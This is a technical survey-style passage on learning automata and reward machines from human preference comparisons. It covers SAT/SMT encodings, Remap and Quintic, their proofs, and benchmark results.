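For a verdict of "equal", the ranks must be the same. An SMT solver can treat the ranks as whole numbers. A SAT solver can do this with a little more work, using Boolean variables *h*(*i*, *r*) that mean state *i* has rank *r* or higher. Ranks 0 to *k* − 1 are enough, since *k* states have at most *k* different ranks. Then rank(*i*) > rank(*j*) becomes "if *h*(*j*, *r*), then *h*(*i*, *r* + 1)" for each *r* from 0 to *k* − 1, where *h*(*j*, 0) is always true and *h*(*i*, *k*) is always false.

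With strict ranks, the encoding doesn't need labels. No state can rank above itself, so a strict comparison forces its two traces to end in different states and adds an edge to the consistency graph. In the coffee example, the three comparisons produce the same four edges as the labels, and the smallest automaton again has three states. If a teacher ranks *n* traces in a strict chain, all *n* need different colours, so the automaton has at least *n* states.

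But the edges don't record which trace won, so the ranks are still necessary. Suppose a teacher prefers *a* to *b* and *bb* to *aa*. If *a* and *aa* share one colour and *b* and *bb* share another, each edge joins two different colours and the automaton is deterministic. However, the first verdict requires the first colour to have the higher rank, and the second requires the opposite. No two-state automaton fits these verdicts. Three states are enough: a start state, a high-ranked state for *a* and *bb*, and a low-ranked state for *b* and *aa*.

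Numeric ranks cannot express the "incomparable" verdicts that Rahmani and Fu allow. Encoding these verdicts would require a variable for "state *i* is better than state *j*", another for "states *i* and *j* have the same rank", and conditions that keep these relations consistent across every three states. This adds about *k*³ conditions, regardless of the number of comparisons.

Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether a *k*-state preference automaton fits a set of comparisons is NP-complete. They convert traces labelled as successes or failures into comparisons in which all successes are equal, all failures are equal, and every success beats every failure. A *k*-state DFA fits the labels exactly when a *k*-state preference automaton fits these comparisons, so a fast method for fitting comparisons would also give a fast method for DFA identification.

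Rahmani and Fu's own learner does not use the solver. It groups traces that the teacher has called equal, directly or through a chain of ties, and gives each group its own rank. It then goes through the prefix tree from the shortest prefixes to the longest and merges each node with an earlier one, unless that would combine two different ranks. This is fast, and they prove that it finds the smallest automaton for the teacher's whole ordering if the data are rich enough. This requires, among other things, that every tie between traces in the data follow from the recorded verdicts.

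The coffee example lacks those ties. The teacher has not compared ε, *o* and *oc* with each other, so the algorithm gives each a different rank and ends with four states. If the teacher adds that they are equal, the algorithm finds the three-state automaton. A solver finds three states from the original comparisons because it can give two uncompared traces the same rank.

### Trading labels for comparisons

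The learner of Shah and colleagues chooses its own questions. In each round, it finds two automata that fit all the answers so far and at most four traces that tell such automata apart. It picks one of these traces to have labelled and two to have compared, each time choosing the question whose least helpful answer would rule out the most candidates. It then asks one of the two questions, based on how much effort each kind takes and how useful each has been so far.

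In the main experiment, a robot moves around a grid of coloured tiles. It must reach a yellow recharging tile and avoid red lava. If it steps in blue water, it must visit a brown drying tile before recharging. The robot already knows the rule about lava and recharging and has to learn the rule about drying. A simulated teacher ranked traces at random, except that it never ranked a failed trace above a successful one, and it answered "incomparable" about a tenth of the time.

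Shah and colleagues fixed the cost of a comparison at 1 and varied the cost of a label. As the label cost doubled, the learner used fewer labels, with an average of 2.03 more comparisons for each label it avoided. L*, which uses no comparisons, needed 11 labels and two equivalence queries for the same task. The new learner used fewer than 11 labels once a label cost 4, but it used more queries in total. The equivalence queries also helped it a lot, because the simulated teacher knew the true automaton and could always return a trace on which the learner's automaton was wrong.

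The researchers also tested the learner on the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of seven small automata. This time they designed the teacher's ranking by hand. In automata with a dead end, for example, failing traces ranked higher if they took longer to reach it. For language 5, the average number of labels fell from 11.4 without comparisons to 8.4 when a label carried the same penalty as a comparison, and to 4.2 when its penalty was eight times as large.

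The table gives averages over 20 trials with a label cost of 8. The last two columns give the total cost of labels and comparisons, excluding equivalence queries, which were equally frequent with both methods.

| Language | Labels, no comparisons | Labels, with comparisons | Comparisons | Total cost, labels only | Total cost, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
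| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

In language 5, one of the best cases, the learner saved 7.2 labels by asking for 9.1 comparisons and cut the total cost by more than half. In languages 4 and 7 it also saved labels, but it asked for so many comparisons that the total cost was higher than with labels alone. The figure of about two comparisons per label is therefore specific to the robot task, since for language 4 it was nearly nine. Shah and colleagues say that the large and variable number of comparisons leaves room to improve how the learner picks its questions.

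The number of questions can also grow quickly with the size of the automaton. Language 4 accepts strings with at most two 0s in a row, and the researchers generalised it to other limits. With a label cost of 8, going from three states to six raised the average number of labels from 5.1 to 23.6 and the number of comparisons from 34.1 to 218.6.

Growth was much slower in a second test, where the automaton read only one symbol and checked whether the trace's length was a multiple of some number. Going from five states to 40 raised the number of labels from 1.0 to 11.3 and the number of comparisons from 2.9 to 31.4. But this family is unusually easy because, with one symbol, the states form a line that loops back, which leaves only *k* possible shapes for *k* states. The learner also relied heavily on equivalence queries, which rose from 6.4 to 22.6. Reward automata usually have several events,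 so the first test is probably the better guide.

### Finding contradictory answers

If a teacher labels *co* a success and *oc* a failure, but prefers *oc* to *co*, no automaton of any size satisfies the acceptance clause. The unsatisfiable core consists of the two labels and the comparison. At least one of these three answers is wrong, but the core doesn't show which, so dropping all three, as the learner of Shah and colleagues can do, also discards correct answers. When the simulated teacher erred more often on language 6, the learner still worked but needed more questions.

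Not every mistake produces a core. For a cycle of preferences, the acceptance clauses only require the automaton to accept all the traces in the cycle or reject them all, so the formula is contradictory only if those traces have different labels. A learner can find cycles by searching the comparisons directly, as Shah and colleagues also suggest, and with strict ranks the solver finds them itself. A wrong label on a single trace may not cause a contradiction either, because the solver can fit it by adding states, which makes the automaton larger than it should be.

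Ulyantsev and colleagues handle wrong labels by letting the solver ignore up to *K* of them. Each label gets a variable *f*, and the label's condition applies only if *f* is false. Further clauses allow at most *K* of these variables to be true. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no automaton with *k* states fits the data even with *K* labels ignored. The same method would work for comparisons. Its main drawback is that the consistency graph can no longer be used, because any edge might come from a wrong label.

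### Remap's table of unknown values

Remap, which Hsiung and colleagues first posted in 2023, also works with final states, but it takes the states from a table instead of using a solver to find them. It adapts the table that L* fills with labels. The rows are prefixes, the columns are suffixes, and each cell stands for the value of the trace formed by joining its prefix and suffix. Since Remap's teacher only compares traces, the cells contain unknowns, and the learner records which unknowns are larger and which are equal. Whenever the teacher says two traces are equal, the learner replaces their two unknowns with one, so the table never has more distinct unknowns than there are classes.

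In the paper's main example, the events are *a* and *b*, and a trace has value 1 if it consists of any number of *a*'s followed by one *b*, and value 0 otherwise. The learner knows that the possible values are 0 and 1, but not which value each trace has.

The learner starts by comparing ε, *a* and *b*. The teacher says that ε and *a* are equal and that *b* is better, so the learner writes α for the first two and β for the third, with β > α. No row yet represents a state with value β, so the learner adds the prefix *b* and compares *ba* and *bb* with the rest. Both are α. Every event now leads to a known row, so the learner has a two-state automaton. A solver (Z3) then finds values that satisfy β > α, in this case α = 0 and β = 1.

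This automaton is wrong, because it gives *bab* the value 1. The teacher returns *bab* as a counterexample, along with its true value, 0. The learner adds *bab* and its prefixes as rows, and two rows now conflict. The prefixes ε and *ba* both have the value α, but adding *b* gives β after ε and α after *ba*. They cannot be the same state, so the learner adds a column for the suffix *b*:

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by *b* |
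|---|---|---|
| ε | α | β |
| *b* | β | α |
| *ba* | α | α |
| *bab* | α | α |

There are three different rows and therefore three states. The teacher accepts the resulting automaton.

The table also explains Remap's minimality theorem. If two prefixes have different rows, the teacher has ranked them differently after some suffix, so no automaton that fits the comparisons can put them in the same state. Any such automaton needs at least as many states as there are different rows, and Remap's automaton has exactly that many. It is always minimal for the data collected so far and, once the teacher confirms it, for the teacher's whole classification. Because the learner chooses which traces to compare, the table has no gaps, and the learner never has to try one state, then two, then three, as a SAT-based learner does.

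### What the teacher must reveal

In Remap, the solver only assigns values to the unknowns, and the comparisons may allow several assignments. If the possible values are 0, 1 and 5 and the table contains only α and β, then β > α allows three assignments. A wrong assignment leads to a counterexample, and the guarantees assume that the teacher then gives the trace's true value. Once every possible value appears in the table, the order allows only one assignment.

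Hsiung and colleagues prove that each counterexample means either that the automaton has too few states or that some values are still missing or wrong. With *m* possible values and *n* states in the final automaton, Remap needs at most *m* + *n* − 1 equivalence queries. In the example above the limit is four, and the learner used two.

A user who needs only the order of the classes does not, in principle, need their true values. The teacher could reject an automaton by giving two traces that it ranks in the wrong order. Hsiung and colleagues define this weaker kind of correctness but require exact values, which matter if an agent will receive them as rewards.

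### Results on 14 tasks

Hsiung and colleagues tested Remap on four tasks in an office grid and ten in a crafting game. In one office task, the agent has to bring paper to a desk without hitting an obstacle. The teacher was a program that knew the true reward machine. Six of the reward machines for the crafting tasks allowed two different transitions for the same input, so the researchers first added states to make them deterministic.

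The researchers ran Remap 100 times per task with a teacher that checked each proposed automaton only on randomly drawn traces. The share of correct automata rose towards 100% as the number of traces per check increased. They counted an automaton as correct only if it agreed with the true one on every trace in a large test set, which had up to 24.6 million traces for the hardest tasks. Agents trained with the learned automata eventually earned as much reward as agents trained with the true ones.

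The number of comparisons depends on how the learner ranks the traces in its table. The original version compared every pair, which takes 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 traces. A later version sorts the new traces and merges them into the sorted list. With exact equivalence queries, it needed about 0.2114 *N* ln *N* comparisons for *N* traces, which is about 1,460 for 1,000 traces and 19,500 for 10,000. L* would need one label per trace, so at these sizes the later version needs about 1.5 to 2 times as many queries.

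All of this assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake. A single wrong "equal" answer merges two classes throughout the table, and Remap cannot undo it. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work. *PALS*, by Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, extends L* with a source of preferences that can change during learning. The system looks for moves that the preferences rank above those of its current automaton, and it corrects the preferences if the automaton breaks a safety rule. However, it learns automata that describe how to play a game, rather than reward automata.

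### Judging the last step or the whole run

Remap's experiments learn reward machines from comparisons that rank traces by the output of the final state. In a reward machine, that output is the reward for the last event alone. Most people would not compare traces this way. In the example above, *b* ranks above *ba*, although *ba* contains the same rewarded *b*.

The same thing happens in the coffee errand. The true machine gives a reward of 1 on delivery and 0 at every other step. The trace "coffee, office" therefore has value 1, while "coffee, office, nothing" has value 0, the same as a run where nothing happens. A person comparing whole runs would probably call the first two traces equal, since the coffee arrives in both.

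With such answers, Remap would learn a "delivered" state that keeps the value 1 for the rest of the run. This describes the person's judgements well but makes a poor reward machine, because the agent would receive 1 at every step from the delivery onwards. In a run of 20 steps, delivering at step 5 would give a total reward of 16, and delivering at step 15 would give 6. The earlier construction solves this problem by making the reward at each step equal to the change in class, so the agent receives 1 for the delivery and nothing afterwards.

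That repair works for people who judge a run by how it turned out, but not for those who add up what happens along the way, like the teacher who always wants more coffee. For them, the solver would run out of permitted values for the classes. One alternative is to ask which of two final events deserves the larger reward, given what came before. This matches what Remap learns, but it requires the person to design rewards step by step, which comparisons were meant to avoid. The other is to change the learner so that it compares sums, as Hsiung and colleagues later did with Quintic.

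People may also make finer distinctions than the automaton's classes allow. If the only classes are failure and success, Remap's teacher must call any two failures equal, even if one run stopped at the office door and the other never found the coffee. Comparing a new trace with a known failure then gives the new trace's label, since "equal" means failure and "better" means success, so Remap doesn't need labelled examples. But if a person prefers the run that reached the door, there are three ranks, and the solver finds no solution with only two permitted values, whereas the acceptance clause allows that preference.

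## Learning from compared sums with Quintic

Quintic, which Hsiung and colleagues adapted from Remap, learns from a teacher who compares the total rewards of runs instead of their final classes. It fills a similar table of unknowns and uses the same two kinds of question. In Remap, an answer of "equal" proves that two unknowns are the same, but a tie between two totals doesn't, because different rewards can add up to the same sum. Quintic therefore has to guess which unknowns are equal, and most of the algorithm is a search for the right guesses.

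### One unknown for each trace

Quintic puts rewards on states. Each trace *x* in the table has one unknown, *v*(*x*), which is the reward of the state where *x* ends. The value of the whole trace, *G*(*x*), follows from a recursive rule. The learner must know in advance which of four rules the teacher uses:

| Valuation | Value of the empty trace | Value after one more event *e* |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted sum | 0 | *G*(*xe*) = *G*(*x*) + *v*(*xe*) |
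| Discounted sum | 0 | *G*(*xe*) = *G*(*x*) + γᵏ⁺¹*v*(*xe*), where *x* has *k* events |
| Product | 1 | *G*(*xe*) = *G*(*x*) × *v*(*xe*) |
| Final class | *v*(ε) | *G*(*xe*) = *v*(*xe*) |

The product rule suits probabilities because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. It requires positive rewards. Under the last rule, Quintic learns from the same comparisons as Remap.

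The first three rules build each value on the value of a trace one event shorter, so the table must contain every prefix of every trace in it. When Quintic adds a column for the suffix *ab*, it also adds one for *a*. Remap doesn't need these extra columns, so its tables are generally smaller.

The paper illustrates the undiscounted sum using an automaton with two events, *a* and *b*, and four states with rewards 0, 1, 3 and 5. For example, the trace *ba* leads from the start to the state with reward 3 and then to the state with reward 5, so its return is 8.

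| Trace | ε | *a* | *b* | *aa* | *ab* | *ba* | *bb* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the last state | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The learner sees none of these numbers. It asks the teacher to compare traces and translates each answer into a condition on the unknowns:

- *a* beats ε, so *v*(*a*) > 0;
- *b* beats *aa*, so *v*(*b*) > *v*(*a*) + *v*(*aa*);
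- *ba* ties with *bb*, so *v*(*b*) + *v*(*ba*) = *v*(*b*) + *v*(*bb*), which means *v*(*ba*) = *v*(*bb*).

These conditions contain no unknown transitions, unlike the encoding for a fixed number of states. Quintic finds the transitions afterwards by treating prefixes with identical rows in the table as the same state. To do that, it must determine which unknowns are equal.

### Equal rewards that comparisons cannot reveal

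Take two traces *xe* and *yf*, where *e* and *f* are the last events. Under an undiscounted sum, the difference between their last rewards is

*v*(*xe*) − *v*(*yf*) = [*G*(*xe*) − *G*(*yf*)] − [*G*(*x*) − *G*(*y*)].

The teacher reveals only the sign of each bracket. Hsiung and colleagues give a decision rule that uses four comparisons:

1. Compare *xe* with *yf*, and *x* with *y*. Unless both verdicts favour the same side, they settle the question. If *y* was ahead of *x* but *xe* is ahead of *yf*, for instance, then *v*(*xe*) must be larger than *v*(*yf*). If both verdicts are ties, the last rewards are equal.
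2. If both verdicts favour the same side, compare *xe* with *x*, and *yf* with *y*. This shows whether each last reward is positive, negative or zero. If the two signs differ, the order of the rewards follows. If both rewards are zero, they are equal.
3. If both rewards are positive, or both are negative, the rule gives no answer.

The next table shows three cases that the rule cannot distinguish. In each, *x* beats *y*, *xe* beats *yf*, and the last events *e* and *f* both increase the return, so the teacher gives the same four answers.

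| *G*(*x*) | *G*(*y*) | *G*(*xe*) | *G*(*yf*) | *v*(*xe*) | *v*(*yf*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The last reward of *xe* is larger in the first case, equal in the second and smaller in the third.

The rule can prove that two rewards are equal only if both are zero or if *x* and *y* have the same return. This is a serious limitation, because a loop in an automaton typically gives the same reward after traces with different returns. Suppose the only event, *a*, always has a reward of 1. The teacher prefers *a* to ε, *aa* to *a*, *aaa* to *aa* and so on. Any positive rewards would produce the same order, so even unlimited comparisons cannot show that the rewards are all equal.

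In the paper's small automaton, the six non-empty traces form 15 pairs, and the rule determines the relation for only four of them: *v*(*b*) > *v*(*a*), *v*(*b*) > *v*(*aa*), *v*(*ab*) > *v*(*aa*) and *v*(*ba*) = *v*(*bb*). It does not establish that *v*(*a*) = *v*(*aa*) or that *v*(*b*) = *v*(*ab*), and the learner needs both equalities to build the right transitions.

The same rule works for products of positive numbers, because taking logarithms turns them into sums. The second step then shows whether each factor is above, below or equal to 1.

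Discounting makes the rule weaker. Suppose γ = 0.9, *x* is the empty trace, and *y* is a single idle event with no reward. If *v*(*xe*) is 1 and *v*(*yf*) is 1.05, the returns are 0.9 and about 0.85, because Quintic discounts the first event too. The traces *x* and *y* tie and *xe* beats *yf*, so the first step would give the wrong conclusion that *v*(*xe*) is larger. To avoid this, Hsiung and colleagues skip the step when *x* and *y* have different lengths. The rule therefore cannot show that two non-zero rewards are equal if they occur at different points in their traces. In the small automaton, it would settle three pairs instead of four.

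The problem disappears if the permitted rewards include at most one positive and one negative number. In the coffee errand, the only rewards are 0 and 1, so the last reward in *co* must be 1 if *co* beats *c*, and the last reward in *oc* must be 0 if *oc* ties with *o*. The solver can deduce this from the list of permitted rewards, even where the decision rule gives no answer. Guessing matters when a task has several rewards of the same sign, such as 1 for a letter and 3 for a parcel.

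### Guessing which rewards are equal

Quintic fills its table and builds an automaton in repeated rounds:

1. It creates an unknown for each new trace and asks for enough comparisons to rank all the traces in the table.
2. It applies the decision rule to every pair of unknowns and lists the pairs that remain undetermined.
3. A MaxSMT solver chooses a permitted reward for every unknown. All the comparisons must hold, and as many undetermined pairs as possible should be equal.
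4. Quintic replaces unknowns that have the same reward with a single symbol. If an event leads to a row that is not yet a state, or two identical rows lead to different rows after the same event, it enlarges the table and starts another round.
5. Otherwise, it builds an automaton and asks the teacher whether it is correct.

The small automaton shows how this can go wrong at first. Suppose the learner is given the possible rewards, 0, 1, 3 and 5, and the teacher's ranking of the seven traces in the table. Ten reward assignments fit the ranking. The next table compares the true assignment with the two that score best under the solver's objective.

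| Assignment | *a* | *b* | *aa* | *ab* | *ba* and *bb* | Undetermined pairs made equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 of 11 |
| Equally good | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 of 11 |
| True | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 of 11 |

Of the ten assignments, the true one and one other tie for the lowest score. Both group *a* with *aa*, and *b* with *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. They lead to the same three-state transition structure, in which the first *b* moves the automaton to a state that it never leaves.

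With rewards of 0, 1 and 3, this three-state automaton ranks all seven traces as the teacher does, but it assigns *ba* a return of 6 instead of 8. In the paper's example, the teacher gives *ba* as a counterexample. Comparing *ba* with the longer trace *aaab* could also have exposed the error, because their true returns are 8 and 6, while the automaton assigns 6 to both.

### Strong and weak feedback

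The teacher says that the return of *ba* is 8 under strong feedback, but only that it is not 6 under weak feedback.

In the three-state automaton, *ba* visits the state for *b* twice, so strong feedback requires 2*v*(*b*) = 8. That would make *v*(*b*) 4, which is not a permitted reward, so the learner can reject this transition structure at once. Weak feedback requires only 2*v*(*b*) ≠ 6, which still allows the rewards 0, 1 and 5. Quintic tests every set of rewards that fits a transition structure before rejecting it, so with weak feedback it would need another equivalence query to reject this structure.

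Quintic stores the feedback as a condition on *G*(*ba*), because the states that *ba* visits depend on the candidate automaton. In another candidate from the paper, *ba* ends in the same state as *a*, so the same feedback becomes *v*(*b*) + *v*(*a*) = 8 or *v*(*b*) + *v*(*a*) ≠ 6.

### Backtracking and deepening the search

When every set of rewards for a transition structure has failed, Quintic undoes its latest guess and tries another. It also adds the counterexamples and all their prefixes to the table, which leads to new comparisons.

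A guess can group the rewards correctly and still produce a wrong automaton if the learner does not yet have the traces that tell two states apart. This happened in the Remap example, where ε and *ba* had the same value and differed only after another *b*. Quintic therefore records that a guess failed for a table with at most *m* unknowns, and it may return to that guess when the table is larger. If every guess has failed for the current table, Quintic adds the shortest missing trace and continues.

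Guessing could also continue forever without producing an automaton, because each guess may create a row that is not yet a state, which enlarges the table and requires another guess. Quintic prevents this with iterative deepening, a standard search method that limits the search depth and gradually raises the limit. Here the depth is the number of successive rounds of guessing. Each successful guess adds one to the depth, and undoing a guess subtracts one. If no sequence of guesses within the limit works, Quintic discards them all, raises the limit by one and starts again.

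The MaxSMT objective determines which guesses come first. It tends to put small automata first but doesn't count states directly. With seven unknowns, for example, groups of five, one and one contain ten equal pairs, while groups of four and three contain nine, so the objective would rank the three groups above the two.

Hsiung and colleagues also tested a second objective that looks at whole rows. A table is closed if every event leads to a row that is already a state, and consistent if identical rows still match after each event. If the table has *N* pairs of rows and a guess makes *E* of them identical, its score is

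- *E* if the table is not closed;
- *E* + *N* + 1 if it is closed but not consistent;
- *E* + 2(*N* + 1) if it is both.

Since *E* is at most *N*, any guess that gives a closed and consistent table scores higher than any guess that does not. When Quintic uses both objectives, it optimises this one first and then uses the original objective to choose among the best solutions.

### Does the search always find the target?

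The paper's completeness theorem states that Quintic searches the whole space of automata. Its short proof relies on the known property that iterative deepening finds a solution if one exists at a finite depth. For this to apply, each step must have finitely many choices and some correct sequence of guesses must end.

If the list of permitted rewards is finite and has *q* entries, *m* unknowns have at most *qᵐ* assignments. Hsiung and colleagues define the list as finite, although their overview of the four valuations gives the rational numbers as the possible rewards for sums. With an infinite list, testing every set of rewards for one transition structure might never end. If the true reward were 1, a learner with weak feedback could try 2, 3, 4 and so on, learning each time only that its latest value was wrong.

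The proof does not explain why a correct sequence of guesses must end, but an argument from L* does. Suppose every guess so far is right and the target has *n* states. Rows that differ belong to different states of the target, so the table contains at most *n* distinct rows. Each repair to a table that is not closed or not consistent adds at least one distinct row, so at most *n* − 1 repairs are possible. If the resulting automaton has too few states, adding a counterexample and its prefixes to the table leads to another distinct row. The correct sequence therefore reaches the target after finitely many rounds, and the rising budget eventually becomes large enough to allow it.

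### What makes the result minimal

The second theorem is that Quintic returns a minimal automaton. According to the proof, iterative deepening finds the shortest sequence of guesses that leads to a correct table, and all correct tables produce the same automaton once duplicate rows are merged into single states.

Only the second of these points matters for minimality. The budget limits the number of rounds, not the number of states. A counterexample with ten events can add ten rows at once, and a single round of guessing may turn them into several new states. A search that tries short sequences first therefore does not try automata in order of size.

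The final equivalence query confirms that Quintic's automaton gives every trace its true value. Under a sum, these values determine the reward at each step, since *v*(*xe*) = *G*(*xe*) − *G*(*x*). Prefixes with different rows therefore need different states, as in Remap. The automaton has exactly one state for each different row, so it is minimal. For discounted sums, the same argument works after dividing the difference by the discount, and for products it works with *G*(*xe*)/*G*(*x*).

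The proof relies on the unstated assumption that different symbols in the final table stand for different rewards. If two symbols received the same reward, the automaton could contain equivalent states, which a fast, standard procedure would merge.

This kind of minimality has three limits. First, it applies only to automata with rewards on states. In the small automaton, the states with rewards 0 and 1 have the same outgoing transitions, so an automaton with rewards on transitions could merge them.

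Second, the automaton is minimal for the teacher's values, but a smaller one may produce the same ordering. Suppose the only event is *a*, the first *a* has a reward of 1, and every later *a* has a reward of 2. Quintic needs three states, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. A two-state automaton with rewards 0 and 1 also ranks longer traces above shorter ones, so it agrees with every possible comparison. The teacher would still reject it because it gives *aa* a return of 2 instead of 3.

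Third, the guarantee covers only the final automaton. Quintic's earlier proposals, unlike Remap's, depend on guesses, so a user who stops the search early has no proof that no smaller automaton fits the same comparisons. The encoding for a fixed number of states can provide such a proof, but only for data the learner already has.

### Results on 25 automata

Hsiung and colleagues tested Quintic on 25 known automata, including some based on reward machines for office and crafting tasks. They tested every combination of the four valuations, strong or weak feedback, and the second objective on or off. Each combination ran 100 times per automaton, for a total of 40,000 runs. They used Z3 as the solver and Remap as the baseline. Quintic learned all 25 automata.

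The effort varied greatly. The table gives approximate upper values, taken from the scales of the paper's plots of each version's averages. The highest values for one automaton may come from different versions, so each row is only a rough guide.

| Automaton | Comparisons asked | Inequalities | Unknowns | Undetermined pairs | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| testB | 40 | 40 | 30 | 300 | 40 seconds |
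| simple_rm_A | 100 | 300 | 60 | 10 | 0.2 seconds |
| simple_craft_t105_A | 400 | 6,000 | 200 | 300 | 2 seconds |
| simple_office_t4_C | 600 | 4,000 | 400 | 40 | 2 seconds |
| simple_rm_B1 | 400 | 6,000 | 300 | 150 | 40 seconds |
| simple_rm_B7 | 1,500 | 60,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 25 minutes |

There are often many more inequalities than questions, probably because a ranking of traces also implies comparisons that the learner never asked for.

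The number of inequalities does not predict solver time well. The office task produced about 100 times as many as testB but took far less time. The number of undetermined pairs does not explain the difference either, since testB and the crafting task both had about 300. Hsiung and colleagues conclude that the time depends partly on the valuation, because Z3 uses different internal methods for different kinds of arithmetic.

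Quintic usually made fewer than 50 guesses, even for automata with more than 1,000 undetermined pairs. The objective therefore seems to be a good guide in practice, although it led to a poor first guess in the small example. But each guess can take a long time. For simple_rm_B7, the plots show roughly 20 solver calls and 25 minutes of solver time, so a single call may take more than a minute.

Discounted sums and products were the hardest valuations, and they generally had the most undetermined pairs. Discounting adds pairs because the decision rule is weaker for traces of different lengths, but the inequalities remain linear. Products also make the arithmetic harder. A preference for *ab* over *ba* becomes

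*v*(*a*) × *v*(*ab*) > *v*(*b*) × *v*(*ba*),

which requires a slower solver for non-linear inequalities. Logarithms would make this linear, but Z3 does not support them.

With final classes, Quintic had no undetermined pairs and made fewer solver calls, but it still took longer than Remap on all but trivial automata. On average, it required at least as many comparisons as Remap under every valuation, and it usually collected many more inequalities, since every wrong guess can enlarge the table and lead to new questions. A user whose teacher compares final classes therefore has little reason to choose Quintic.

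### Which parts of the algorithm matter

**Feedback.** Strong feedback usually reduced solver time but did not consistently reduce the number of guesses. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a strong condition does not necessarily have fewer solutions than a weak one, but this can explain only part of the result. For the same counterexample, strong feedback can leave as many candidates as weak feedback but never more, because any automaton that gives *ba* a return of 8 also gives it a return other than 6. The two kinds of feedback may also lead the search to different guesses and counterexamples.

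The experiments suggest that a teacher can avoid giving exact totals, but that learning then takes more computing time. The teacher must still notice when a total is wrong.

**The second objective.** Looking at whole rows slightly reduced the number of unknowns, guesses, undetermined pairs and inequalities, but solving two optimisation problems took longer than solving one. These small reductions may justify the extra time if each question takes the teacher a lot of time or effort to answer.

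**Iterative deepening.** Limiting the rounds of guessing provides a guarantee for sums, but Quintic learned all 25 automata under both kinds of sum without the limit. Without it, Quintic also learned all 25 under final classes, but failed to finish for some automata under products because it kept enlarging the table along one endless sequence of guesses. The second objective did not prevent this.

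**Counterexamples.** In another test, Quintic could not add counterexamples to the table and instead had to add the shortest missing trace, whether or not it was useful. It ran out of memory on the crafting task simple_craft_t105_A. On simple_office_t4_C under the undiscounted sum, it made up to about 150 solver calls, compared with roughly 20 in the main experiment. The effect on simple_rm_B7 was much smaller. The theoretical guarantee still holds without counterexamples, but Quintic can run out of memory before it finishes.

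### Exact checks and consistent answers

The simulated teacher in these experiments answered equivalence queries by comparing the transitions and rewards of the two automata directly, which a person could not do. Quintic needed few of these checks (the plotted averages were about six or fewer), but its proofs depend on them. Hsiung and colleagues also tested Remap with checks on randomly drawn traces, but did not test Quintic this way.

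Random checks could miss a wrong guess. The three-state automaton from the earlier example gives the right return for every trace with no *b* and every trace whose only *b* is its last event, so a check that drew only such traces would accept it. A teacher who can compare traces but not calculate their returns would have even more trouble spotting the error, because the automaton also ranks *ba* and *bb* correctly among the seven traces in the table.

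Quintic also assumes that every comparison is correct. Suppose the teacher of the small automaton mistakenly calls *a* and *aa* equal. This forces *v*(*aa*) to be 0, although the true reward is 1. No later answer removes this condition, so the true automaton is no longer a candidate. The learner may find that its conditions contradict each other. If they don't, it can keep raising its budget without ever finding an automaton that the teacher accepts.

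The number of comparisons would also be an obstacle for a human teacher. At ten seconds each, 1,500 comparisons would take more than four hours, and a single mistake could spoil the result.

Hsiung and colleagues posted the Quintic paper on 15 November 2024 and had not revised it by June 2025. The final version of their Remap paper, which they presented in 2025 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, does not mention Quintic. The Remap paper lists inconsistent answers, more realistic models of preference, and feedback of varying strength as future work, though Quintic already covers part of the last two. *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (Ferreira, Batz and Silva, 2026) applies SMT solvers to weighted automata, a broader family that overlaps with the automata Quintic learns.

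## Searching for the smallest automaton

A learner with a fixed set of comparisons can try automata in order of size, running the solver for one state, then two, then three, and stopping at the first size that has a solution. This loop works with all the encodings for a fixed number of states, whether "better" means a larger return, a higher final class or success at the task. Quintic, the system of Hsiung and colleagues, does not try automata in order of size.

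### One size at a time

Suppose the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for three states and then finds a solution with four. The result for three also rules out one and two states, because adding a copy of a state to an automaton changes none of its returns or classes, so a smaller automaton that fit the data could be extended to three states. An "unsatisfiable" result at the size just below an automaton's therefore proves that the automaton is minimal for the data. Finding a four-state automaton in another way, such as by merging nodes of the prefix tree, shows only that the minimum is four or less.

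For labelled traces, *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) proves that the loop returns a smallest DFA, in *k* rounds if that DFA has *k* states. The proof assumes that no trace has both labels. With comparisons and unrestricted rewards, the loop stops by the time *k* reaches the number of nodes in the prefix tree, unless the preferences contain a cycle. With a cycle, the loop would run forever, so a learner should check for cycles before starting it.

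The loop can also start above one. Ulyantsev and colleagues describe starting it at the size of a clique in the consistency graph, where a clique is a set of tree nodes that must all have different colours. Under the final-class reading, five traces in a strict chain form a clique, so the loop can start at five.

Under a sum, two traces with different returns can end in the same state, so one strict verdict gives no edge. Two verdicts about the same continuation can give one. If the teacher prefers *co* to *c* but calls *o* and ε equal, an office visit has a positive reward after *c* and none after ε. The traces *c* and ε must then end in different states, and the learner can start at two. (This rule is an inference from the definition of the return, not a result from the papers.)

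### Why "unsatisfiable" takes longest

The solver can stop as soon as it finds a solution, but it has to exclude every transition structure with *k* states before it can return "unsatisfiable". Each of the *k*·|Σ| arrows can lead to any of the *k* states, so there are *k*^(*k*·|Σ|) structures. With two events, there are 2⁴ = 16 structures for two states, 3⁶ = 729 for three and 10²⁰ for ten. A clause learned from a conflict can exclude many structures at once, but the solver still tends to need far more time as *k* grows.

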